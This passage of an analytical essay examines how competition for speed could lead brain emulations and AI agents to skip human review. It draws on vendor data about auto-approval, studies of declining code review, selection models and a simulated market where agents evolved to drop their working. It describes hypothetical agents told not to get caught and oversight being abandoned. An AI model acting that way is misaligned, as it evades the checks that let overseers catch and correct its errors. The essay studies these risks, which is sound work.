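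Speed has a separate limit. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish a step and exchange results before the next can begin. The calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds per step, which fits within the 20 available at five times human speed but not the 10 available at ten times. Extra chips could shorten the calculation, at extra cost, but at 100 times human speed each step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. With today's connections, an emulation of the estimated size could run at no more than about five times human speed, and adding chips wouldn't take it much beyond 100 times.

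The table shows the formula's delivery times at these speeds for the same 40-hour task with four two-hour consultations. The last column shows how much time an emulation would experience between daily checks by a person.

| Speedup k | Delivery with consultation | Delivery without | Gain from skipping | Own time between daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (memo's ceiling) | 16 hours | 8 hours | 2 times | 5 days |
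| 100 (limit of today's connections) | 8.4 hours | 24 minutes | 21 times | 14 weeks |
| 1,000 (Hanson's typical speed) | 8 hours | 2.4 minutes | 201 times | 2.7 years |

At a speedup of 5, a daily check is like the weekly meeting many people now have with a manager. Skipping consultation still brings a gain, but a much smaller one. If people answered within 15 minutes instead of two hours, the gain would drop to a factor of about 1.1 at a speedup of 5, but would still be 26 at a speedup of 1,000. Caplan's worry about expropriation is also less serious at a speedup of 5. A 25-year generation would pass in five human years, so a 0.5% risk per generation would be about 0.1% per human year.

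Other evidence doesn't suggest that the memo is too pessimistic about present hardware. The more detailed of two scenarios in Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report needs about 14 billion billion calculations a second to run a brain at human speed, even without long-term learning. Taken at face value, that is about 200,000 H100-class chips. The memo's estimate is only 20,000, mainly because it relies on updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, and on deleting the weakest connections, which nobody has yet shown to work in simulations of this kind. The memo's speed ceiling is also 600 times the speed of the Fudan simulation, which used simpler neurons on a broadly similar number of chips.

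Hanson was writing about later and more specialized hardware, so the two accounts don't flatly contradict each other. He also expects the first emulations to run near human speed and typical speeds to rise afterwards. The accounts differ more over memory. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson's middle estimate was that memory would become a major part of the cost only for emulations running at about one ten-billionth of human speed. In the memo, memory already determines the cost at human speed. If so, slowing an emulation down would save almost nothing, and its operator would want to run it near the ceiling to get as much thought as possible for the same chip cost.

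### What the cost does to the argument

Even at five times human speed, an hour of such an emulation's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. Nobody would lend Hanson's lawyer the money for a copy at that price. Wages would not collapse, and emulations would not have to compete for subsistence, until the cost had fallen about fortyfold, which would take nearly 11 years if it halved every two years.

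In the meantime, human advice would be cheap. Fifteen minutes of a professional's time would cost $50, as much as running the emulation for less than five seconds. Waiting for the advice would be expensive, because two idle hours would waste $80,000 of computing unless the operator could load another emulation onto the same chips. The operator could reduce the wait by paying someone to be on call, which would add half a percent to the hourly bill. In Hanson's mature economy, however, an emulation works for less than a biological human needs to live on, so the human's time is the expensive part of any consultation.

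Costs might never bring that economy about. Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. The memo forecasts that AI will reach human abilities before then and do almost any mental work far more cheaply than emulations. Emulations would then find work only where somebody wanted a human mind, perhaps for its values or judgement. Such a customer would also have good reason to pay for consultation with biological humans, which would weaken the selection against consulting them. But the emulation would work among AI agents that don't wait for it. If it supervised them, decisions would reach it at the agents' pace, and more would pile up each time it consulted a biological human.

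## What is happening to human review of AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents already face this kind of backlog. An agent can ask for permission a dozen times while its user reads an email, and someone then has to review its output. Most of the data on how users respond comes from programming, where agents are most common, and the largest datasets come from companies that sell the agents.

### From approving to interrupting

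In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission, about 20% of the time. Users with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is stopped.) Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but some interruptions had little to do with oversight. Users gave corrections or missing technical context in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

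Interrupting is also a weaker safeguard than human review. The agent has already started, so an interruption can limit the damage from a bad step but may come too late to prevent it. Interrupting also works only if the user is watching. That is easy for the half of turns that lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

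The study also covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It looked at tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as editing a file. Humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes detected a human where there was none.

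People review agents less on harder tasks, even though these tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who grant agents more freedom, may bring the harder tasks. The first reason is a direct example of speed pressure, because people check least where checking would take the most time.

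As tasks got harder, Claude Code's stops to consult users increased even faster than users' interruptions. Anthropic says it trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous, so developers can evidently keep a fast agent asking questions if they choose to. The study couldn't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

The study has other limits. It covers only one company's models, one of those models did the classifying, and privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying conversations. Customers may also check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The comparison between new and experienced users needs particular care because it includes only people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the beginning, and new users started with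 manual approval because it was the default.

### Automated approval becomes the default

In August 2026, Anthropic changed that default so that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans start in "auto mode", where an automated check decides whether each action can go ahead. In October it announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. Users can still switch back, and Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode that asks before most actions.

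Many users had already turned off at least some permission requests by then. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses these requests, and 62% of users had either tried that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Users approved 97% of the individual actions the agent asked about but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them.

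Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. An approval rate of 97% therefore doesn't prove that people were careless. To distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, Anthropic needed to know what people do when a request is clearly dangerous.

In one study, 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor did a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

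People caught six of the 116 commands that the check let through. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but someone would have had to read every request to catch those six.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept the change, so its comparison deserves some suspicion. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Real users would have to be more than six times as attentive as these testers to match the check. Some surely are, but most probably aren't.

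Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users had chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The company's figure of 25% more finished code changes has the same weakness, and finishing more changes doesn't necessarily mean producing more useful code.

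### Which review goes first?

The requests that users stopped reading were ones whose answers carried little information. Information theory gives a way to measure this. If a reviewer says no with probability p, the average information in each answer, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, when both answers are equally likely. For individual actions, p is 0.03 and each answer carries about 0.19 bits. For plans, p is 0.39 and each answer carries about 0.96 bits. An answer about a plan can therefore give the agent about five times as much information, and one plan may cover dozens of actions. Someone short of time would sensibly give up the action requests first.

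However, this measure doesn't account for the stakes. A smoke alarm rarely sounds, but it is very valuable when it does. Permission requests would be just as valuable if people reliably refused the dangerous ones, but in Anthropic's test they mostly didn't.

OpenAI had made a similar change a few months earlier. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new mode for Codex, the company's coding agent, that stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode. In an example of 10,000 actions from use inside the company, manual mode would have interrupted the user 720 times, while the new mode did so three times. If reading a request takes 30 seconds, a person would spend six hours reading requests in manual mode and a minute and a half in the new mode. By April 2026, most of OpenAI's own use of the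 Codex desktop app ran in this new mode.

Trębacz and colleagues give productivity as one reason for the change, since a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission. They also argue that constant requests make people less safe and can reduce review, because frustrated users turn off the restrictions altogether, write rules that allow far too much, or approve commands they don't understand.

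OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states the company's general rule that everyday low-risk actions should proceed without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) released a more cautious version of this for its Copilot agent. A language model lets through requests that are clearly safe, and the user decides on the rest. Users have to select this mode. Within about six months, three large vendors had each introduced or extended a way for software to give approvals that used to come from a person.

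### Can an agent be safer without human review?

If people miss 86% of dangerous commands, their approval offers little protection, and a good automated check can protect users better. Anthropic's figures contain no evidence that its users became less safe when they stopped clicking "yes". A drop in human review is therefore poor evidence that safety fell, unless the reviewers were catching problems.

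Anthropic still advises users to review by hand any high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on, even though people catch only one dangerous command in seven.

Fatigue is only part of the answer. Somebody who reviews two important changes a week is less tired than somebody facing a fiftieth request in one afternoon, but the testers caught only about 17% even when they were fresh. They also had no warning that one request mattered more than the rest. An engineer who knows that the next command will alter a customer database has a reason to slow down, and probably knows things about that database that don't appear in the command. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage when a question seems worth their time. But nobody has run the same test on experts who review a few high-stakes changes to their own systems, so the advice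 rests more on judgement than measurement.

Besides catching dangerous commands, human review lets users refuse harmless actions they don't want. Colleagues and customers may also have objections that the user hasn't thought of and an automated check doesn't cover. The check can't consent to anything on their behalf, though it can stop an agent from deleting their files.

### Does anyone read the finished work?

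In auto mode, some human attention has moved to the end of the job. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and check web pages before engineers see them, and research agents at Nuro, a self-driving company, that work overnight and return code for people to review in the morning. Reviewing finished work once delays it much less than giving hundreds of approvals along the way. It is unclear whether that final review will last.

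Public records on GitHub offer some evidence. Programmers submit a change as a "pull request", which someone has to accept, or merge, before it becomes part of the project. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents and found that 61% had no recorded review by a person or another AI. Their counts imply that a human reviewer took part in only about 16%.

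In projects where both agents and people worked, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. Human reviewers took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. Most of the unreviewed agent work was in other projects, so the 61% may reflect where agents work more than how reviewers treat them. A developer may also read an agent's code before submitting it, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked.

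In those shared projects, though, people reviewed agents' work differently from other people's. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with fewer than 2% on people's pull requests. Some of what the records count as review is therefore closer to giving the agent its next task.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of AI agents' code became more common over time, even though speed pressure might be expected to reduce it. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. Developers seem to have become more careful after first merging agents' code unchecked.

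How reassuring this is depends on who did the reviewing. For 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. The comparable figure for people's own pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. When the concern is pressure to work fast, the developer is closer to an author, because they have a personal interest in finishing quickly.

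Reviews may also be getting less thorough. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, mostly during the first half of 2025. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest work. Approval of pull requests from humans in the same projects did not rise. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the trend persists after allowing for the size of each change, but it used the same collection of pull requests, so it isn't independent confirmation.

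The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, so L in the formula for delivery time more than tripled, as one would expect if agents were filling the queue for reviewers' attention. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload best explain the pattern, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved during those months, a sensible reviewer would also have approved more and commented less.

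These findings don't necessarily conflict with the recovery that Agarwal and colleagues found, since more pull requests could be getting a review while reviewers put less effort into each one.

Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at five projects where almost all the agent work came from one product, Devin. When nobody else had approved a pull request, it was still merged 61% of the time if a person wrote it, usually by that person, compared with 12% if an agent wrote it. When a deadline is close, an agent without permission to merge can't skip review the way an employee with that permission can.

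Human reviewers also seem to help agents' work get accepted. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 68% of agent pull requests that only people had reviewed, compared with 45% of those that only AI had reviewed, but people may have picked the more promising ones. AI-written code also takes people more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on it than on human-written code.

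Private companies may be harder to study. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where coding agents acted through employees' accounts and the company used approval records as evidence that it followed its rules. There, an approval in an employee's name doesn't show that the employee read anything. Vendors also differ in how much authority they give AI reviewers. According to the same paper, Anthropic's AI reviewers comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any, while GitHub's can approve pull requests.

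### The price of speed

Some customers will pay more for a faster agent, which gives a rough idea of what time is worth to them. In February 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun offering a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster for six times the normal price. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a newer model had a fast mode that ran up to 2.5 times faster for twice the normal price. Extra speed has become much cheaper, though the listed prices don't show how many people buy it.

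How much a buyer gains depends on how often the agent has to wait for people. Take the earlier example of a 40-hour task with four two-hour consultations, and suppose the agent normally works ten times faster than a person.

| | Normal mode (k = 10) | Fast mode (k = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery with consultation | 12 hours | 9.6 hours |
| Delivery without | 4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Gain from skipping | 3 times | 6 times |

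Paying double gets the work done 1.25 times as fast for a customer who keeps the consultations and 2.5 times as fast for one who drops them. Dropping them also saves eight hours by itself and adds nothing to the bill unless something goes wrong. Customers who have paid for speed therefore have a stronger reason to drop the consultations, and more customers will have that reason as the price of speed falls.

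### Slow organizations

Outside programming, an agent's questions often cause only a small part of the delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI's effects will be limited more by how fast human organizations change than by how fast its abilities improve. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

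Adding a fixed delay of D hours to the formula shows how much this matters. The gain from skipping consultation becomes

(T/k + nL + D) / (T/k + D).

With no fixed delay, an agent working at 100 times human speed would finish the 40-hour task 21 times faster by skipping review. If the result must then wait six months for a trial or a permit, skipping review speeds up the whole process by only about 0.2%. Hardly anyone would take a serious risk for so small a gain, however fast the agent is.

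Slow steps can speed up, though. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every bottleneck, and they ask how drug testing could become faster and more efficient. If reform cut the six months to one day, skipping the same four questions would make delivery about 1.3 times faster. As an organization removes its other delays, human consultation takes up a larger share of the total time.

Programming also shows how quickly review can change when no one has to rebuild an organization. A week after announcing the change, Anthropic altered a default setting that controls how new sessions handle approval for most individual and team users. It gave large business customers more time so their administrators could examine the change first. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study, and programmers can usually test code and undo a mistake before it reaches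 anyone else. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it, so review would cost more there, and dropping it would be riskier.

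## Is it the same selection process in both cases?

In January 2010, Carl Shulman gave a seminar in Oxford called *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The abstract treats the two together, as intelligent programs that could do almost any human job and would be cheap to copy, and considers how evolutionary pressures would act on the copies. Shulman's 2010 paper on emulations uses much of the same wording. On this view, how easily people can copy a program matters much more than whether it began as a brain scan.

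Emulations and agents would both be easy to copy, but they differ in other ways that affect how selection works.

| | Emulations | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The people scanned, their saved states, and edits to their minds | Models, training runs and permission settings |
| What a new copy inherits | A whole mind, including its memories and habits | A model, a set of instructions, or just one setting |
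| Who chooses | Owners and customers, and perhaps the emulations themselves | Developers, vendors, users and regulators |
| How fast a variant spreads | As fast as buyers can find hardware for more copies | Within a day, if a vendor changes a default |
| Who bears the cost of errors | The emulation, its owner, and anyone else affected | The owner or user, the vendor, and anyone else affected |

An owner who wants an emulation that asks fewer questions has to scan a different person, start from a different saved state (a stored copy of a mind at one moment) or edit the mind. The owner of an AI agent can often change a setting instead.

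Unlike children, copies of software inherit what their predecessors have learned. HUN-REN, Hungary's research network, makes this point about AI that can evolve, and it also applies to emulations. If an emulation learns at work that questions to biological humans are rarely worth the wait, every later copy starts out with that lesson. Agents can also inherit individual parts. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's observation that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. A company can copy a rival's approval rule without changing the rest of its own agent, whereas an emulation's habit of consulting humans comes with the rest of a person.

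*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists developers, consumers and regulators as the people whose choices affect which AI models get used, banned or copied. Emulations might belong on that list too, since they could have a say in their own copying, as Hanson's contract lawyer does.

The biggest difference is speed. Every extra emulation needs a computer to run on, but a vendor can change the settings of agents that are already running, as Anthropic's new default in August 2026 showed. In that case, one company made a decision for most of its customers. This isn't selection in the usual sense, because no group of agents outgrew another. Selection may have come earlier, if the company was losing business to faster rivals, or may come later, if rivals copy a change that worked. A vendor can also reverse a default just as quickly. An owner whose emulations had lost the habit of asking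 for human review could restore an old saved state, but would lose everything the emulations had learned since.

### Does competition favour selfish AI?

The best-known argument that selection will favour harmful AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that competition may have more influence than developers' intentions on which AIs spread, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. An AI is selfish in this sense if it spreads at others' expense, even if it doesn't aim to.

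Suppose most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. That agent can do everything the others can, and more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and spread. Oversight disappears more gradually. Staff check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction the company drops the checks for efficiency.

An instruction to consult people is also a constraint, and in some respects a more burdensome one than a ban on lawbreaking. The ban holds a company back only when breaking the law would be profitable, but consultation takes time on every task that calls for it.

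In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced and asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many such models. He wanted any model to take into account that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that they can use contracts to give AIs good incentives, much as they do with human workers.

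### How fast could skipping spread?

A simple model, which extends the first section's estimate of how skipping could spread, shows why Cowen's additions matter. It has only two types of mind, consulters and skippers. In each round, buyers compare results and choose again, and the skippers grow w times as fast as the consulters. If p is the skippers' share of the population, their odds are p/(1 − p), and these odds multiply by w every round. After t rounds,

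pₜ/(1 − pₜ) = wᵗ × p₀/(1 − p₀).

If skippers start at 1%, their odds are 1 to 99, so they reach half the population when wᵗ = 99.

| w | Rounds for skippers to grow from 1% to half | Share of skippers that errors would have to remove each round to cancel the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 94 | 5% |
| 1.25 | 21 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 67% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured w for emulations or for agents. Twenty-one rounds would take nearly two years if buyers reconsidered monthly, but three weeks if they reconsidered daily. w would also probably change over time. As fewer minds asked questions, people would answer the remaining questions sooner, and skipping would bring less advantage.

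Errors can reverse the result. With a speed advantage of 1.25, if skippers' mistakes drive away 24% of their business each round, w is 1.25 × 0.76, or 0.95, and the skippers slowly die out. But if strangers bear three quarters of the damage from the same mistakes, the skippers lose only 6% of their business. Then w is about 1.18, and the skippers reach half the population in under 30 rounds.

There is a little evidence that people respond to this kind of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found fewer unsafe choices when the private risk was highest, though the estimate was imprecise.

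Cowen's two additions would also work by changing w. Customers who prefer careful AIs would take their business away from careless ones, at least where they could see the carelessness, and a good contract would make whoever caused the damage pay for more of it. Either could push w below 1 and overturn Hendrycks's conclusion, but neither writer estimated the quantities that determine whether this would happen.

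Selection also needs variation. If there are no skippers, their odds stay at zero, however large w is. A vendor could keep skippers out of its own product by giving users no way to turn review off, though those users might then move to a rival product.

Variation would be harder to remove from emulations, because copies of even the most conscientious person would go on to have different experiences. Shulman suggested that copies could consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values diverged. That would keep a single lineage uniform, but rival lineages would still differ.

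### Honest people, careless work

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) give a detailed example of selection that changes what people do without changing anyone's values. They simulated 100 research laboratories whose scientists never cheat. Each lab's effort on its methods is set on a scale from 1 to 100, and more effort means fewer false findings but slower work. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Periodically, an old lab closes and a new one opens with a slightly altered version of a successful lab's methods.

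The labs begin with an effort of 75. At that level they start a study in about 63% of time steps and wrongly support 5% of the false hypotheses they test. Since only one new hypothesis in ten is true, about 36% of their positive findings are false. A lab with the minimum effort of 1 starts a study in every time step and wrongly supports 67% of false hypotheses, so about 88% of its positive findings are false. But it publishes nearly nine times as much. When Smaldino and McElreath let effort evolve, it fell towards the minimum, although no lab lowered its own standards. Careful labs closed, and the new labs had mostly learned from labs that published more.

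Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether checking would help. In some runs, half of all studies were attempts to repeat published work, and a lab whose finding could not be repeated lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its lowest level.

A simpler version of the simulation, with two types of lab, showed why. Once repeat studies were common, careful labs could do better on average. But a few careless labs were lucky enough to avoid being caught. Those labs had the best records, and new labs learned from the labs with the best records.

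The two-type model can mislead when people copy only the top performers, because skippers can then spread even if they do worse on average. The employers Shulman describes, who train thousands of copies of an emulation and keep the best, would be selecting this way, as would a company that picked the agent with the highest test score.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and got the same main result. It also found a programming error that had distorted one graph. In the corrected version, labs that could choose how often to repeat earlier work did almost nothing else for a while, because careless repeat studies were an easy way to publish. Checking can therefore become careless too if people get credit for how much of it they do.

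Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran a similar experiment with real AI agents. Each population had 20 agents that used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Over 25 rounds, they answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. In one market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) it wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a profitable agent's.

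At the start, the average agent wrote 309 tokens per problem, enough to use up its starting balance of 1,000 units in five rounds. By the final round, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy had dropped from 37% to 10%. The surviving instructions told agents to answer without any working, in phrases like "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from one original agent.

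In another market, tokens were free but agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. An agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money, and average accuracy rose to 94%. When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, a change that could have been due to chance. Rewording the instructions therefore doesn't explain the collapse to 10%.

The agents never learned how the market paid them or whether their answers were right, so they couldn't have decided to cut corners. The underlying model also stayed the same throughout. Writing out the working is a bit like consulting someone, because it takes time and usually improves the answer. The first market rewarded agents for skipping the working, and their answers got worse as a side effect. Few real customers would keep paying for answers they knew were wrong, but many can't easily check. Pilgrim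 and colleagues didn't test a market that charged for both tokens and mistakes, which would be closer to most real markets.

Side effects like this could be worse with emulations, because an employer has to take the whole person. If people who ask few questions also tend to care less about the answers, an employer who selected for speed would unintentionally select for indifference too.

### Breeding or natural selection?

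Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but deny that it will therefore produce selfish AI. Dog breeding meets the same conditions. When a dog attacks people, breeders kill it or stop it from having puppies, and most breeds have ended up friendly. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight is choosing. An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AI is thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which systems to build and release.

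Competition between companies needn't change this. Airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. In the two-type model, careless airlines had a w below 1. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its designers understand so little of how it works.

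Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue for more precaution. They and Boudry both regard uncontrolled evolution of AI as a serious threat, but disagree about how close it is. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their earlier objection that anyone can copy and modify openly released models, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that markets can favour a quick release over a safe one. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still not blind. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people making their own choices without a central plan. If someone breeds an AI for a harmful purpose, the AI serves that person's aims, which are the source of the harm.

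This is a good answer to Hendrycks's prediction of selfish machines, but it does little to relieve speed pressure. A perfectly domesticated agent would obey an owner who told it to skip human review, and the owner can gain from this even when everyone together loses, as in the first section's example. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since some breeders want aggressive dogs. The comparison with airlines has a similar gap, because a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, while an agent's mistake may harm people who aren't its customers.

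### Who would breed the emulations?

The domestication reply is weaker for emulations. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry suggests asking whether a superhuman computer evolved through natural selection, because that process tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. An emulation's hardware wouldn't have evolved, but its mind would have, and would bring a human's wish to survive. Breeding may not remove that wish. Boudry points out that cattle still struggle when distressed, even after thousands of years of domestication.

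If biological humans owned the emulations and decided which to copy, as Caplan expects, the emulations would be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. The reply would then apply to emulations about as well as it does to AI agents. It would also have the same gap, because an owner in a hurry could choose the emulations that ask for human review least often.

Cowen's point that people copy the AIs that please them would also apply to emulations, as long as most buyers were biological humans. In Hanson's mature economy, most buyers are emulations, and they might not care whether a supplier had consulted anyone outside their own society.

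The point about contracts applies better to emulations than to agents. An agent has no wages or savings to lose, so any penalty falls on the people responsible for it. An emulation with property could pay for its mistakes, or pay a deposit before starting a risky job. But an emulation that earned only enough to rent its hardware would have almost nothing to pay with.

If emulations controlled their own copying, they would be "feral" by the domestication test. Boudry and Friederich don't think this alone would make selection blind. Intelligent minds in charge of their own reproduction could plan it and choose which traits to keep. In Shulman's example, an emulation about to make two copies, and who cared equally about both, would want each to care about the other and might train them to do so. It could also train them to keep consulting biological humans.

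However, such planning would control only the emulation's own lineage. A rival lineage that skipped consultation could still outbid it for hardware. Foresight would protect consultation only if most lineages acted on it together.

Science offers a real example of people seeing a problem and failing to fix it. In 1962, a widely cited paper urged psychologists to run studies large enough to detect the effects they were looking for, and others repeated the advice for decades. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect that was there, and this showed no sign of improving over the period. Many researchers may have misunderstood the statistics, but those who understood them still had a reason to run small studies. Small studies are cheaper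 and quicker, so a scientist who ran only large ones would have had fewer publications when applying for a job.

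## Does the shared pressure weaken the case for human-derived minds?

If competition would stop both emulations and AI agents from consulting people, there is a short argument against treating emulations as the safer route:

1. Competition makes any fast mind stop consulting biological humans, whatever the mind came from.
2. The case for human-derived minds depends on their consulting biological humans.
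3. So competition weakens that case.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is true only if customers pay for speed, the harm from mistakes falls largely on somebody else, and emulations run on far faster hardware than today's, since otherwise the gain would not be large. Even then, premise 2 is too simple, because the usual safety case includes four claims about emulations (inherited values, answerability, familiarity and trusted copies), and not all of them depend on consultation.

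### Which claims would suffer?

Answerability would suffer most, because it needs people who can tell a mind that it is wrong. An emulation that has stopped asking for human review loses that correction, but so does an agent whose owner has turned review off. Both would become less safe, so nobody would have a new reason to prefer the agent.

Speed pressure could reduce people's familiarity with emulations more than their understanding of agents. People learn how a colleague is changing mainly by talking to them, and a fast emulation would have little time for that. Researchers can study an agent's internal workings afterwards, from recordings, without making the agent wait. They could record an emulation too, but they might not understand the recording.

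The plan to have trusted copies do safety work would go faster without consultation, as long as the developers had copied the right people.

Inherited values don't depend on consultation either, and they matter more when nobody is checking. Suppose a mind's own values lead it to act acceptably in a fraction g of the cases that matter, and people catch and stop a fraction c of its bad actions. Things go acceptably in

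g + (1 − g)c

of cases. If people catch the same fraction of bad actions from an emulation (E) and an agent (A), the emulation's lead is

(g_E − g_A)(1 − c).

The lead grows as c falls. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that g is 90% for the emulation and 80% for the agent.

| Bad actions that people catch | Emulation | Agent | Emulation's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
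| 20% | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| None | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

Emulated minds and AI agents both get worse as checking disappears, but the difference between them becomes five times as large. If agents had the better values, the same arithmetic would favour them.

The result changes if the emulation's only advantage is that people can check it more easily. Suppose both minds have a g of 80%, and people catch 90% of the emulation's bad actions but only 70% of the agent's. The emulation then leads by 98% to 94%. When checking stops, the emulation loses this lead because both minds fall to 80%.

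The shared pressure to skip human review weakens the case for emulations mainly for people who favoured them because they would be easy to supervise. People who favoured them for their inherited values now have more reason to prefer an emulation to an agent, though also more reason to be nervous about building either.

This assumes that g stays the same without the checks, which is doubtful. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarizes an argument from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. As Hanson paraphrases it, knowing that natural selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Natural selection produced human brains, so the argument applies to emulations as well. People would also know how the original person had lived, but nobody has lived as a fast, copyable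 program. A reply to Hanson, *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, is more hopeful about human-derived minds, suggesting that a digital human might solve the alignment problem very well. It describes current AI systems and their training as far from that.

### If competition changes values too

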